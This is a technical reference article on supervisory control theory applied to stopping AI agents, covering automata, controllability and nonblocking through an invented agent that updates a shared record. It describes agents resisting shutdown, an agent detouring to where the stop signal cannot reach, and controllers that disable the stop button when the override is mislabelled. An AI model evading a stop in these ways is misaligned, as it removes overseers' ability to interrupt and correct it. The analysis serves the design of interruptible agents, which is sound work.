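# Human override as an uncontrollable event in supervisory control theory

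## Plants, events and supervisors

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering. It provides a method for computing controllers for systems that change in discrete steps, such as when a machine starts, a part arrives or a message gets lost. The engineer supplies a model of everything the system could do and a requirement on what it is allowed to do. An algorithm then works out which steps the controller has to prevent, and when. The model also includes events that no controller can prevent, such as a machine breaking down.

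A human's order to stop or pause an AI agent, called an override, can go into the model in the same way, provided that nothing on the agent's side can prevent it. One can then ask precisely how a computed controller will respond to the override and whether the agent can still finish its work.

The companion report on AI agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives three practical reasons for making agents interruptible. An agent that carries out a plan of many steps can compound an early mistake, some of its actions can't be undone, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist a shutdown to preserve its goals. Interruptibility means that the people in charge of an agent can at any moment safely pause it, redirect it, stop it or undo what it has done, and that the agent can't interfere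 with the means of doing so. The report advises developers to build the stop mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning. This doesn't determine how the agent arranges its work to allow for a stop, so a stop might still interrupt a task that does harm when left unfinished.

### Origins of the theory

By 1980 control engineers had a mature theory for processes described by differential equations, and they applied it mainly in the process industries and space programmes. The theory did not cover factories, road traffic or databases. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that researchers studying those systems relied heavily on simulation, or on queueing models and Markov chains, and that designers worked by hand through trial and error, with informal checks. Often nobody clearly separated the controller from what it controlled.

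W. Murray Wonham, a control theorist at the University of Toronto, taught Peter Ramadge in the spring of 1979 and took him on as a doctoral student. According to the University of Toronto's *Memorial Tribute to Walter Murray Wonham* (2023), the two started supervisory control theory in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham presented it in a two-page conference paper, *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (1982). They took the finite automaton from computer science and divided its events into those an outside agent can prevent and those it cannot.

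Wonham and colleagues recall that the reception of supervisory control theory ran "from indifference to hostility". Computer scientists found its use of automata trivial, control engineers found it impractical, and one anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". A third journal accepted the full account, Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, which appeared in 1987. Their 1989 survey for a wider engineering readership, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, contains the definitions that are still the usual starting point.

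### Events, strings and automata

An event is an instantaneous change that carries a label, such as "packet sent" or "machine breakdown". The basic theory represents the order of events but not their timing. Ramadge and Wonham justify this simplification for properties that do not depend on timing. The model can therefore represent whether a stop comes before or after another event, but not whether it comes two seconds late.

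The symbol $\Sigma$ denotes the finite set of events. A string is a finite sequence of events, and the empty string $\varepsilon$ contains none. The set of all strings over $\Sigma$ is $\Sigma^*$, and a language is a set of strings. A prefix of a string is any initial part of it, including $\varepsilon$ and the whole string. The language that describes what a system can do must contain every prefix of each of its strings, because a system that has gone through three events had earlier gone through only the first two.

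Most systems can produce infinitely many strings, so one needs a finite way to describe them. An automaton does this. Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, defines it as five things together:

$$G = (Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, Q_m)$$

Here $Q$ is a finite set of states, $\Sigma$ is the set of events, $q_0$ is the initial state, and $Q_m$ is a chosen subset of $Q$. The transition function $\delta$ maps a state and an event to the next state. It is a partial function, undefined when the event cannot occur in that state. Applying $\delta$ one event at a time extends it to strings of events. The automaton is deterministic because the same event in the same state always leads to the same next state.

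Two languages now follow. The first contains every string the system can produce:

$$L(G) = \{\, s \in \Sigma^* : \delta(q_0, s) \text{ has a value} \,\}$$

The other contains those strings that end in one of the chosen states:

$$L_m(G) = \{\, s \in L(G) : \delta(q_0, s) \in Q_m \,\}$$

The marked states, $Q_m$, are those that count as acceptable ends or resting points. *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata* (Keiren and Reniers, 2025) gives a stable state and a completed task as typical cases. The system need not stop in a marked state. In an example by Ramadge and Wonham, a machine can be idle, working or down. Only the idle state is marked, so $L_m(G)$ contains the complete work cycles, and the machine can start another cycle after each one. Cai models an office printer with much the same three states but marks both idle and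 working, because the printer is behaving normally in both. The modeller chooses which states to mark according to the system's purpose, since its physics does not determine the choice.

### Events that nobody can forbid

In control engineering, the system to be controlled is called the plant. Its automaton $G$ describes everything the plant could do if nothing restrained it. The requirement is separate, so $L(G)$ contains every string the plant can produce, even disastrous ones. The theory also separates the plant from the controller that acts on it, which Ramadge and Wonham regard as the main advantage of their model.

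The theory then divides the events into two sets that do not overlap:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_c \cup \Sigma_u$$

A controller can forbid the controllable events, $\Sigma_c$, but can never forbid the uncontrollable events, $\Sigma_u$, when they are possible in the plant. Ramadge and Wonham give breakdowns, lost packets and outside disturbances as examples of uncontrollable events. As a rough guide, Keiren and Reniers associate controllable events with the plant's actuators and uncontrollable events with its sensors.

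An event is labelled controllable or uncontrollable according to whether the available technology can prevent it. In Cai's printer model, a user can cancel a job halfway through, and this event, "manual_stop", is controllable. One requirement Cai considers is that nobody should ever stop the printer by hand, since doing so might cause mechanical trouble. A controller can enforce this by disabling "manual_stop" whenever the printer is working. That may be sensible for a printer. But if a human's override of an AI agent is also labelled controllable, the algorithm can compute a controller that switches off the stop button when that makes the requirement easier to meet.

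The mathematics allows the override to be modelled as an event that the supervisor can disable. The modeller excludes this by placing the override in $\Sigma_u$, the set of uncontrollable events, but must also build the real system so that no component under the controller's command can block the signal.

### An agent that writes to a shared record

The plant in the table below is an example invented for this reference. An agent updates a record that other people use. The agent starts idle, begins a task and is then ready to act. It can write to the record directly or take a detour, doing the work somewhere the human's stop signal does not reach and delivering the result from there. A stop during a direct write corrupts the record.

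The four controllable events are *begin*, *write*, *detour* and *deliver*. The two uncontrollable events are *written*, which occurs when a write finishes, and *stop*, which is the override. Each cell gives the next state, and a dash means the event cannot occur.

| State | *begin* | *write* | *detour* | *deliver* | *written* | *stop* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (idle) | 1 | – | – | – | – | H |
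| 1 (ready) | – | 2 | M | – | – | H |
| 2 (writing) | – | – | – | – | 0 | X |
| M (out of reach) | – | – | – | 0 | – | – |
| H (halted) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| X (corrupted) | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The agent starts in state 0, which is marked because an idle agent has no unfinished task. The table does not specify whether H should also be marked. The requirement is that the agent never reaches X, the forbidden state. No transitions leave H or X, so the model does not include restart or repair.

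The press, which is the arrival of the override, is distinct from the halt, which is the agent stopping. In the model, they coincide in states 0 and 1, where a single transition takes the agent to H. In state 2, the press comes at a bad moment and the agent ends up in X.

The string *begin, write, written* takes the agent from state 0 to 1, then to 2, and back to 0. The plant can produce this string, so it belongs to $L(G)$, and because it ends in a marked state, it also belongs to $L_m(G)$. The string *begin, write, stop* takes the agent from 0 to 1, then to 2, and then to X. This string also belongs to $L(G)$, although the requirement forbids it.

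The string *begin, detour, stop* is not in $L(G)$, because *begin* and *detour* take the agent to M, and the row for M has no entry under *stop*. A human may press the button while the agent is in M, but the press does not reach the agent, and no event occurs in the model. A press can reach the agent again once it delivers its result. The string *begin, detour, deliver, stop* takes the agent from 0 to 1, to M, back to 0, and finally to H.

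### What a supervisor does

The controller in this theory is a supervisor. It watches the events so far and forbids some of the events that could come next. Ramadge and Wonham define it as a map

$$f : L(G) \to \Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \{\, \gamma : \Sigma_u \subseteq \gamma \subseteq \Sigma \,\}$$

For each string $s$ that the plant may have produced, $f(s)$ is the set of events that the supervisor permits next. The condition $\Sigma_u \subseteq \gamma$ requires every permitted set $\gamma$ to contain all the uncontrollable events. The plant in the table has four controllable events, so after any string the supervisor can choose from $2^4 = 16$ sets, all of which contain *stop* and *written*. Some papers, such as *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), instead list the controllable events to disable, which gives the same information.

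An event occurs only if the supervisor permits it and the plant can generate it. In state M, every supervisor permits the override event *stop*, because a supervisor must by definition permit every uncontrollable event. But *stop* still cannot occur there, because the agent is out of reach and the plant cannot generate the event.

The supervised system is the plant running under the supervisor's control. Its language $L(f/G)$ is defined recursively. It contains the empty string, and if it contains a string $s$, it also contains $s\sigma$ for every event $\sigma$ such that $\sigma \in f(s)$ and $s\sigma \in L(G)$, and it contains no other strings. The marked strings of the supervised system are the strings of $L_m(G)$ that are still possible under supervision, $L_m(f/G) = L_m(G) \cap L(f/G)$.

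Since $f$ depends on the whole string, it can treat the same state differently according to how the plant reached it. Suppose the agent should make no more than one direct write. After *begin* the agent is in state 1, and the supervisor permits *write*. After *begin, write, written, begin* the agent is in state 1 again, but the supervisor now forbids *write*, so the plant can continue only with *detour* or *stop*. In a similar example from Cai, the owner of a printer should repair it after the first breakdown and sell it after the second. A supervisor based only on the printer's current state could not enforce this.

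A small automaton can often implement a map defined on infinitely many strings. For the rule of one direct write, two memory states are enough, "no write so far" and "one write begun". The memory automaton runs alongside the plant, and an event occurs only when both can take it. The combination has ten reachable states, while the plant alone has six.

This growth is harmless here but a serious obstacle elsewhere. Wonham and colleagues give the example of a workcell with ten machines of five states each, whose joint model has about ten million states. Much of the later research in the field was on ways to avoid such large computations.

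### Forbidding without forcing

A classical supervisor forbids events but never makes one happen. Wonham and colleagues explain that the founders chose the word "supervisor" for this reason, because engineers usually think of a "controller" as something that forces. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, likewise write that the supervisor determines which events may occur and the plant makes the final selection among them.

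If the agent is in state 1 and the supervisor forbids both *write* and *detour*, the only event left is *stop*. The agent then waits in state 1 until a human presses stop, however long that takes. The supervisor can only forbid the other events, not make *stop* happen. An extension of the theory adds forcible events, which a supervisor can make happen ahead of others.

Reniers and Cai quote earlier authors who object to the classical picture because real machines do not produce events spontaneously until something restrains them; they usually wait for commands and respond. This objection is fair for a conveyor belt but weaker for an agent built on a language model, which proposes actions of its own accord while the harness, the software around the model, admits or refuses them. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies the theory in this way and counts the agent's tool calls,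 messages and memory writes as controllable, because the enforcing software may refuse them. The theory fits actions that pass through the harness well, but the supervisor cannot forbid an action that bypasses the harness, so an accurate model has to list that action as uncontrollable.

### Computing a supervisor from a requirement

The theory's main use is synthesis, which means computing the supervisor from the plant and the requirement instead of writing it by hand. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate it with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway lets only one of the animals through, in only one direction, and the supervisor can shut every door except one, which the cat uses. The supervisor must keep the animals from ever being in the same room and always leave a way for both to return to the rooms where they started, while otherwise giving them as much freedom as possible.

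The plant has 25 states, one for each way of placing the two animals. The computation first removes the states in which the animals share a room and those from which they cannot return to the start. It then removes states that are harmless in themselves but from which the cat could reach a forbidden state through the door that will not shut. The resulting supervisor needs only two states of memory. While both animals are at home, either may leave. Once the cat has left, the supervisor keeps the mouse in its room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays in, and the mouse may enter only rooms from which it can get back.

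The requirement for the agent in the table is that no string may lead to X. The only event that leads there is *stop*, the event that the supervisor may not forbid.

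## Controllability: a stop that cannot be prevented

A supervisor has to permit every uncontrollable event, but whether an event is uncontrollable depends on the supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham describe these events as ones "over which the controlling agent has no influence". The person at the stop button fully controls whether it is pressed, so a modeller must decide who or what the supervisor is before classifying the override as uncontrollable. The plausible candidates are the decision-making part of the AI agent, the harness around it, and the human.

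### Whose event the override is

Suppose the supervisor is the agent's decision-maker, the part that chooses what to do next. The plant is then everything the decision-maker acts on or receives signals from, including the tools, the shared record and the human with the button. A button press reaches the decision-maker the same way a breakdown or a lost packet does, so the override is uncontrollable. This setup suits the question of what an agent would do about its own off switch, but the theory's guarantees hold only if the decision-maker behaves exactly as the computed supervisor would. Writing the supervisor's rules into a language model's instructions does not ensure this. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* points out that a rule such as "never deploy without approval" is then only a request to the model.

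If the harness is the supervisor, the language model becomes part of the plant, and the harness can refuse its proposals. The human remains in the plant too. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* treats human decisions as uncontrollable, along with tool results, incoming messages and incidents. Each event in its model has one label for who is responsible (an agent, a human or the environment) and another for whether the harness can refuse it. A human's approval is labeled as human, and as uncontrollable because the harness cannot refuse it.

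That harness executes a proposed tool call only if it passes four checks. The proposal must name a known action, a validator must accept its arguments, the action must be possible in the current state, and the supervisor must permit it. The last two checks depend on the action and the state, not on the proposal's wording. The safety proof therefore covers every possible sequence of proposals, even from a model an attacker has taken over. The proof assumes that no action bypasses the harness and that the plant model matches the running system.

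If the human is the supervisor, the agent is the plant and the override is a command that the supervisor gives. Pressing the button switches to the smallest set in $\Gamma$, which contains exactly the uncontrollable events. These are now the things the agent and its surroundings can do that the human cannot prevent, such as finishing a write that is already under way. We could then use the theory to compute when the human should press the button.

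This is closer to what people usually mean by human control, and some industrial systems work this way. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018) describes a trained operator authorized to take over from the automation and issue commands that change the plant's course. But a supervisor in the theory is a mathematical map that never makes a mistake. According to the paper, operators in an emergency may not always issue sensible commands, though engineers usually assume they will. The paper therefore adds a model of human decision-making to the control loop and uses it to divide the work between the operator and the automation.

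When the question is how an agent should arrange its work around a stop that may come at any time, the human belongs in the plant and the override is an uncontrollable event. The mathematics is the same whether the supervisor is the agent's own decision-maker or a harness. In practice, the choice affects what people have to trust, because a harness can follow the computed rules even when the model inside it does not.

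### The press and the halt

The label "uncontrollable" applies only to the press. Whether the agent then halts depends on the transitions in the plant.

If a stop button is wired to nothing, the event *press* can still occur in every state of the model, but it never changes the state. No supervisor can forbid *press*, so labeling it uncontrollable is correct, even though the human can never stop the agent.

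A more realistic plant has two events, *press* and *halt*. Suppose the agent from the shared-record example is in state 1, ready to act, when a press arrives. It moves to a new state, having received the order but not yet stopped. From there *halt* leads to H, but *write* is still physically possible. If *halt* is controllable, a supervisor may forbid it and permit *write*, and the agent carries on as if nobody had pressed. If *halt* is uncontrollable, no supervisor can forbid it, but *write* may still happen first, because the plant determines which permitted event occurs.

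The engineer can add a requirement that the agent must not begin, write, detour or deliver after a press. A supervisor can enforce this because all four events are controllable. The agent then takes no new action, but a write already under way may still finish, and the model does not specify when *halt* will occur. These complications do not arise in the original table, which rests on the assumption that any press that reaches the agent halts it at once.

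A working controller for small drones treats the pilot's instruction and the autopilot's response as separate events. *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (Quan, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) defines 37 events for a remotely piloted drone. Eight are instructions from the pilot, eight are changes of flight mode by the autopilot, and 21 are sensor readings and health checks. The pilot's moving a switch to "return to base" is one event, and the autopilot's change to return mode is another. The autopilot makes that change only if the navigation sensors and propellers are healthy, the radio link works, the battery will last and the drone is far enough from the base. Otherwise the drone keeps hovering under manual control. When the pilot moves the switch to "land", the autopilot changes to landing mode whether or not these conditions hold.

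Quan and colleagues label both the pilot's instructions and the mode changes controllable, and only the sensor and health events uncontrollable. This seems harmless in their implementation, because the flight software reads the position of the pilot's switch and then looks up the one mode change that the supervisor permits. But if a requirement had left the pilot's order to land out of some state, the synthesis algorithm could have disabled the order there. If the order had been labeled uncontrollable, the same omission would have shown up as a violation of the condition defined below.

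Philosophers who write about shutting down AI systems also separate the press from the halt. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the task as designing agents that shut down on request (the halt), do not try to prevent the request (the press), and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He limits the first two demands to specified circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. An uncontrollable press satisfies only part of the second demand, because the agent cannot disable the button but could still, for example, go where the signal does not reach.

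European law also mentions both the press and the state in which the halt leaves the system. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". A working button is not enough in the shared-record example, because a stop during a write halts the agent but leaves the record corrupted. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the obligations for one large group of high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, after an amendment postponed them from August 2026.

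### The controllability condition

The condition that connects a requirement to the uncontrollable events is called controllability. Let $K$ be the set of strings that the requirement allows, all of them strings the plant can produce. Its prefix closure $\overline{K}$ contains every prefix of every string in $K$, and so includes all the partial histories on the way to an allowed string. Then $K$ is controllable with respect to the plant $G$ if

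$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L(G) \subseteq \overline{K}$$

The set $\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u$ contains every string made of an allowed history followed by one uncontrollable event. Intersecting it with $L(G)$ keeps only the strings that the plant can produce. The condition requires all of these to be allowed histories too. Equivalently, for every $s$ in $\overline{K}$ and every uncontrollable event $\sigma$, if $s\sigma$ is in $L(G)$, then $s\sigma$ is in $\overline{K}$.

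Felli, Yadav and Sardina (2016), in *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition*, say less formally that uncontrollable events cannot "push" the system out of a controllable requirement. In their example, a user can switch an industrial machine on, operate it and switch it off. While the machine is on, it may break, and the user can then repair or dismantle it. Breaking is the only uncontrollable event. The requirement that the machine never break is not controllable, because a break can follow any history in which the machine is on. The requirement that nobody ever dismantle the machine is controllable, because it rules out only dismantling, which the user can choose not to do.

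The condition covers any number of uncontrollable events in a row, although it is defined for one at a time. If an allowed history stays allowed after a stop, the longer history is also in $\overline{K}$, so the condition applies to it again. A stop followed by a power failure and a lost message therefore cannot violate a controllable requirement, if the model includes all three events.

A controllable requirement is one that a supervisor can enforce, but it can still be unsafe. The plant's whole language $L(G)$ is always controllable, because it contains every string the plant can generate, and in the example these include the strings that corrupt the record. The rule that the agent may make at most one direct write is also controllable, because only the controllable event *write* can break it. Yet the rule permits the string *begin, write, stop*, which ends in X.

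The word has a different meaning in the older control theory of continuous processes. There a system is controllable if a suitable input can steer it from any state to any other in finite time. Consider a cart on a track whose state consists of its position and velocity, and whose only input is a push or pull. It is controllable in this sense, because a well-chosen sequence of pushes and pulls can bring it to any position at any velocity. For a linear system with $n$ state variables, written $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, the test is whether the matrix

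$$[\,B \;\; AB \;\; \cdots \;\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

has rank $n$. For the cart $n$ is 2, and the matrix has rank 2.

That test involves only the plant and its inputs. In supervisory control theory, controllability is a property of a requirement relative to a plant, so the same plant can have some requirements that are controllable and others that are not. The continuous notion concerns whether the controller can bring the system to a chosen state, while the supervisory notion concerns whether events the controller cannot prevent can take the system beyond a chosen limit. An uncontrollable override, in this theory, is one that the AI agent cannot block, which has little to do with the everyday fear of an "uncontrollable" AI.

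### When a supervisor exists

Controllability determines which behaviours a supervisor can bring about. Let $K$ be a nonempty set of strings in $L(G)$. Ramadge and Wonham state that a supervisor $f$ with $L(f/G) = K$ exists if and only if $K$ is controllable and contains all prefixes of its strings.

One half of the proof starts from a given supervisor $f$. The supervised language $L(f/G)$ contains all its prefixes, because its definition builds each string one event at a time. If the plant can produce an uncontrollable event $\sigma$ after a string $s$ in this language, then $\sigma$ is in $f(s)$, because every supervisor permits every uncontrollable event. So $s\sigma$ also belongs to the supervised language, as controllability requires.

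The other half constructs a supervisor. Suppose $K$ is controllable and contains its prefixes. For each $s$ in $K$, let

$$f(s) = \Sigma_u \cup \{\, \sigma \in \Sigma_c : s\sigma \in K \,\}$$

This supervisor permits all uncontrollable events, as it must, and permits a controllable event only if the resulting string is in $K$. After a string outside $K$, it can permit any event, because the supervised system will never produce such a string.

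It remains to show that the supervised system produces exactly the strings in $K$. Both languages contain the empty string. Suppose they agree on all strings up to some length, take such a string $s$ that belongs to both, and consider one more event $\sigma$:

- If the supervised system can produce $s\sigma$ and $\sigma$ is controllable, then $s\sigma$ is in $K$, because $f$ permits no other controllable events.
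- If the supervised system can produce $s\sigma$ and $\sigma$ is uncontrollable, then $s\sigma$ is in $K$, because $K$ is controllable.
- If $s\sigma$ is in $K$, then the plant can produce it and $f$ permits $\sigma$, so the supervised system can produce it as well.

The languages therefore agree on strings that are one event longer, and by induction they agree on all strings. The proof uses controllability only where the next event is uncontrollable and the supervisor cannot disable it.

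Ramadge and Wonham also give a version for marked strings, which end in an acceptable resting point. Here the supervisor must allow exactly the marked strings in $K$, and every history must still be completable to one of them. For such a supervisor to exist, $K$ must again be controllable and must also satisfy $\overline{K} \cap L_m(G) = K$. The second condition means that if a prefix of a string in $K$ is marked in the plant, $K$ must include that prefix too.

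The theorem applies to every supervisor, whether an algorithm computed it or a programmer wrote it by hand. Any controller that works by forbidding events but cannot forbid the override produces a controllable language. If a developer's description of an agent's permitted behaviour is not controllable, no such controller can produce exactly that behaviour.

### The write that a supervisor has to forbid

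In the shared-record example, the agent must never reach X. Let $K$ contain every string in $L(G)$ that does not end in X. Since no transitions leave X, a string that does not end there never passed through it, so $K$ contains every prefix of its strings.

The requirement depends only on the current state, so one can test controllability state by state instead of string by string. The next table lists the uncontrollable events that the plant can generate in each state other than X.

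| State | Uncontrollable event | Next state | Still allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (idle) | *stop* | H | yes |
| 1 (ready) | *stop* | H | yes |
| 2 (writing) | *written* | 0 | yes |
| 2 (writing) | *stop* | X | no |
| M (out of reach) | none | – | – |
| H (halted) | none | – | – |

The condition fails in the row for *begin, write*. This string is in $K$ because it takes the agent only to state 2. The plant can follow it with *stop*, which is uncontrollable, but *begin, write, stop* is not in $K$. So $K$ is not controllable, and by the theorem no supervisor can prevent reaching X while permitting everything else.

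For a requirement that depends on the past, such as the limit of one direct write, the same test runs over pairs of a plant state and a memory state. According to Ramadge and Wonham, the computation grows at most in proportion to the product of the numbers of states in the two automata. PyTCT, the program that accompanies Cai's textbook, has one function that tests controllability and another that lists the states where it fails. For the requirement that a printer never break down, the second function returns the working state. For the shared record, controllability fails at state 2.

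The supervisor cannot forbid *stop* in state 2, so it has to keep the agent out of state 2. The agent can enter that state only through *write*, which is controllable. Let $K'$ contain the strings of $L(G)$ in which *write* never occurs. The agent can now be only in states 0, 1, M and H, and no uncontrollable event in those states leads to X or produces a *write*. So $K'$ is controllable, and the supervisor that enforces it always permits every event except *write*. The agent can now do its work only by taking the detour through M, where no stop can reach it.

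If the modeller had labelled *stop* controllable, the only uncontrollable event would be *written*, which leads from state 2 back to state 0, and the original $K$ would pass the test. After *begin, write*, the formula from the proof gives the permitted set {*written*}, so the supervisor disables the button whenever a write starts and enables it again when the write ends.

The model doesn't guarantee that *written* will ever occur, so if the write hangs, the stop button won't work. Some designers might still want to delay the stop briefly to keep the record intact, since a write may take only a fraction of a second. They need a model that includes time, so that the requirement can limit the delay.

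### What the agent has to give up in advance

More generally, suppose *stop* is uncontrollable and the plant offers it after every string in $\overline{K}$. Controllability then implies that for every allowed history $s$, the string $s$ followed by *stop* is also allowed. The agent may therefore enter a state only if a stop in that state would be acceptable. Since the supervisor cannot prevent the stop once the button is pressed, it has to forbid the earlier action that would have made the stop harmful.

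That action may come some steps earlier. Cai describes a warehouse robot that moves between areas, some of which have traffic lights between them. The robot must never enter the area where people work. From one part of the storage shelves it can drive straight into that area without passing a light, so the supervisor has to turn an earlier light red to keep the robot away from those shelves. Cai's advice is to "act earlier", and for an override this means considering the effects of a stop before the agent starts the action that a stop could interrupt.

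Many requirements need no such restrictions in advance. Only *write* can break the limit of one direct write, so the supervisor can permit everything else and refuse the second write when the agent attempts it. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* has a similar rule that an agent cannot execute a task more times than humans have approved it. Each execution uses up one approval, and the harness refuses an execution when none is left. A human decision can add an approval but cannot break the rule, so the harness can wait until the agent proposes the forbidden step. Restrictions in advance become necessary when an uncontrollable event can itself break the requirement, as a badly timed stop does.

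An engineer who finds this too restrictive can change the plant instead of the supervisor. Suppose the agent prepares the new version of the record next to the old one, and the event *written* replaces the old version with the new one in a single step. A stop during the preparation would then leave the old record intact, so the transition from state 2 under *stop* would lead to H instead of X. The requirement never to reach X would be controllable with *write* permitted, and the human could still stop the agent during a write. This also comes closer to the halt in a safe state that the AI Act calls for. It requires changing the record's software, which a supervisor cannot do, and it is not possible for actions such as sending an email or starting a chemical reaction, where there is no old version to keep.

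How much the supervisor must restrict the agent also depends on how many of the agent's actions it can block. Suppose the agent has its own access to the record, so a harness can control when the agent begins a task but cannot block a write. Then *write* is uncontrollable. State 2 is still unacceptable, since a stop there leads to X. State 1 is now unacceptable too, because *write* can take the agent from there to state 2 and no supervisor can prevent it. The harness therefore has to forbid *begin*. The supervised system can then produce only the empty string and *stop*. Its language is controllable and the record is never corrupted, but the agent never does any work.

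## Nonblocking: whether a stopped agent counts as finished

Controllability does not ensure that the agent can finish its work, so the theory has a second condition, nonblocking. Nonblocking requires that, whatever has happened so far, the system can still reach a marked state, meaning an acceptable end or resting point. If a human can stop the agent, the halted state must either be marked or allow the system to reach a marked state later.

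### Deadlock and livelock

Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020), in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, build the definition from two properties of states. A state is reachable if some string leads to it from the initial state. It is coreachable if some string leads from it to a marked state. An automaton is nonblocking if every reachable state is coreachable. In terms of languages, a supervisor $f$ is nonblocking if

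$$\overline{L_m(f/G)} = L(f/G)$$

Every string the supervised system can produce is then the beginning of a string that ends in a marked state.

A system can fail this condition through deadlock, where it sits in an unmarked state and no event can occur, or through livelock, where events keep occurring but can never bring it to a marked state. In the shared-record example, state X (corrupted) is a deadlock because no transitions leave it. If H were unmarked and a halted agent kept sending status messages that left it in H, this would be a livelock, since no number of messages would take the agent back to 0.

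Blocking states do no harm if the supervised system cannot reach them, so synthesis removes them, as in the cat-and-mouse maze. It also removes any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and repeats both steps until there are no more states to remove.

### Marking the halted state

Suppose the modeller marks only state 0, where the agent is idle. No transitions leave H, so H is not coreachable and the supervisor has to keep the agent out of it. But the agent starts in 0, and *stop* leads from 0 to H. Even a supervisor that forbids all four controllable events cannot prevent the string *stop*. The algorithm removes H and X, then has to remove 0, and it returns no supervisor because 0 is the initial state.

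This happens because the marking makes a return to idle the only acceptable outcome. If the modeller had also mislabelled *stop* as controllable, the algorithm would have disabled the button in every state instead of returning nothing.

Suppose the modeller also marks H. X stays unmarked because a corrupted record is not an acceptable final state. The supervisor that forbids only *write* is now nonblocking, because the agent can take the detour and deliver from state 1, it can deliver from M, and 0 and H are marked.

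This marking makes the nonblocking condition too easy to satisfy, though. If a supervisor forbids both *write* and *detour*, then after *begin* the agent can only wait in state 1 for a human to stop it. Since *stop* leads to the marked state H, state 1 is coreachable, and the supervisor counts as nonblocking even though the agent can never finish a task.

The algorithm would not return this supervisor for the plant as it stands, because forbidding only *write* leaves the agent more freedom. It would return this supervisor if a further requirement ruled out the detour, for instance because the stop signal does not reach M. The agent would then begin tasks it could not complete.

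### Separate markings for finished and halted

One remedy is to distinguish between kinds of marked state. Schmidt, de Queiroz and Cury (2007), in *Hierarchical and Decentralized Multitasking Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give each kind of task a colour, and a state can carry several colours or none. A system is strongly nonblocking if it can still reach every required colour from any state it reaches. Their example is a hypothetical factory with eight devices that makes two products. It has eight colours, one for each finished product and six for conditions such as a buffer being able to empty again. The plant has 3,456 states, and a single supervisor that keeps all eight colours reachable has 45,504. The time needed to compute such a supervisor grows only polynomially with the size of the model. *Multitasking Synthesis* (2024), part of the documentation for the discrete-event systems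 library libFAUDES, describes a function that does this.

Strong nonblocking suits a factory that must be able to make both products repeatedly, but not a system with a final stop. If state 0 is coloured "done" and state H is coloured "halted", H fails the test because no string leads from H to 0.

In *Generalised Nonblocking*, Malik and Leduc (2008) define a condition that fits better. The modeller chooses a set $\alpha$ of states from which the system must be able to finish, and a set $\omega$ of states that count as finished. The system is $(\alpha, \omega)$-nonblocking if it can reach some state in $\omega$ from every reachable state in $\alpha$. For the shared record, $\alpha$ contains the unstopped states 0, 1, 2 and M, and $\omega$ contains only 0. An agent that nobody has stopped must then always be able to return to idle, but this requirement does not apply at H. The supervisor that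 forbids both *write* and *detour* now fails the condition at state 1.

If the plant has separate events for the press and the halt, the engineer can add a second pair of sets to require that H be reachable from every state after a press. Combining supervisors that satisfy such a condition gives another that does too, so a most permissive one still exists. Checking the condition is no harder than checking ordinary nonblocking.

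A supervisor that forbids *begin* is still nonblocking, because the agent never leaves the marked state 0. Malik and Leduc describe the same difficulty with the dining philosophers, a standard computing problem where five philosophers share five forks and each needs two to eat. If the marked state is the one where everybody is thinking, a system in which nobody ever eats is nonblocking. Their solution is to check separately, for each philosopher, that the system can always reach a state where that philosopher is eating. The corresponding check for the agent is that it can always reach state 2 or M, the two states in which it does its work.

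| Supervisor forbids | Only 0 marked | 0 and H marked | Unstopped states must reach 0 | Unstopped states must also reach 2 or M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *write* | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| *write* and *detour* | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| *begin* | fails | passes | passes | fails |

If a requirement rules out the detour, these conditions lead to three different results. With 0 and H marked, the agent begins tasks and gets stuck. When unstopped states must be able to reach 0, the supervisor forbids *begin* and the agent stays idle. When they must also be able to reach 2 or M, no supervisor exists. This last result is the most useful, because it shows the engineer that this plant cannot do the job while the stop signal can interrupt it, and that the record's software has to change.

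### Resuming after a stop

The modeller can also let a stopped agent go back to work by adding an event *resume* that leads from H to 0. H is then coreachable even if 0 is the only marked state, and the supervisor that forbids only *write* is nonblocking.

Unfortunately, the supervisor that forbids *write* and *detour* is also nonblocking. From state 1, the string *stop, resume* takes the agent to state 0, so a human could always get it out of state 1 by stopping and restarting it. Generalised nonblocking does not exclude this supervisor either, because it does not restrict the events along the way.

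*Supervisory Control with Progressive Events* (Ware and Malik, 2014) illustrates the problem with a computer that plays a board game. The supervisor should keep the computer from losing and ensure that the game can always end in a win or a draw. If the players can reset the game at any time, a nonblocking supervisor may let the computer play into a hopeless position, since a reset followed by a better game would still lead to a marked state.

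Their remedy is to choose a set $\Sigma_p$ of progressive events, the only events that count as ways of finishing. The system is $\Sigma_p$-nonblocking if every string $s$ it can produce can be extended by a string $t$ of progressive events alone so that $st$ ends in a marked state. The other events can still occur. A program can check the condition by searching backwards from the marked states along progressive events only, which takes no more computation than before.

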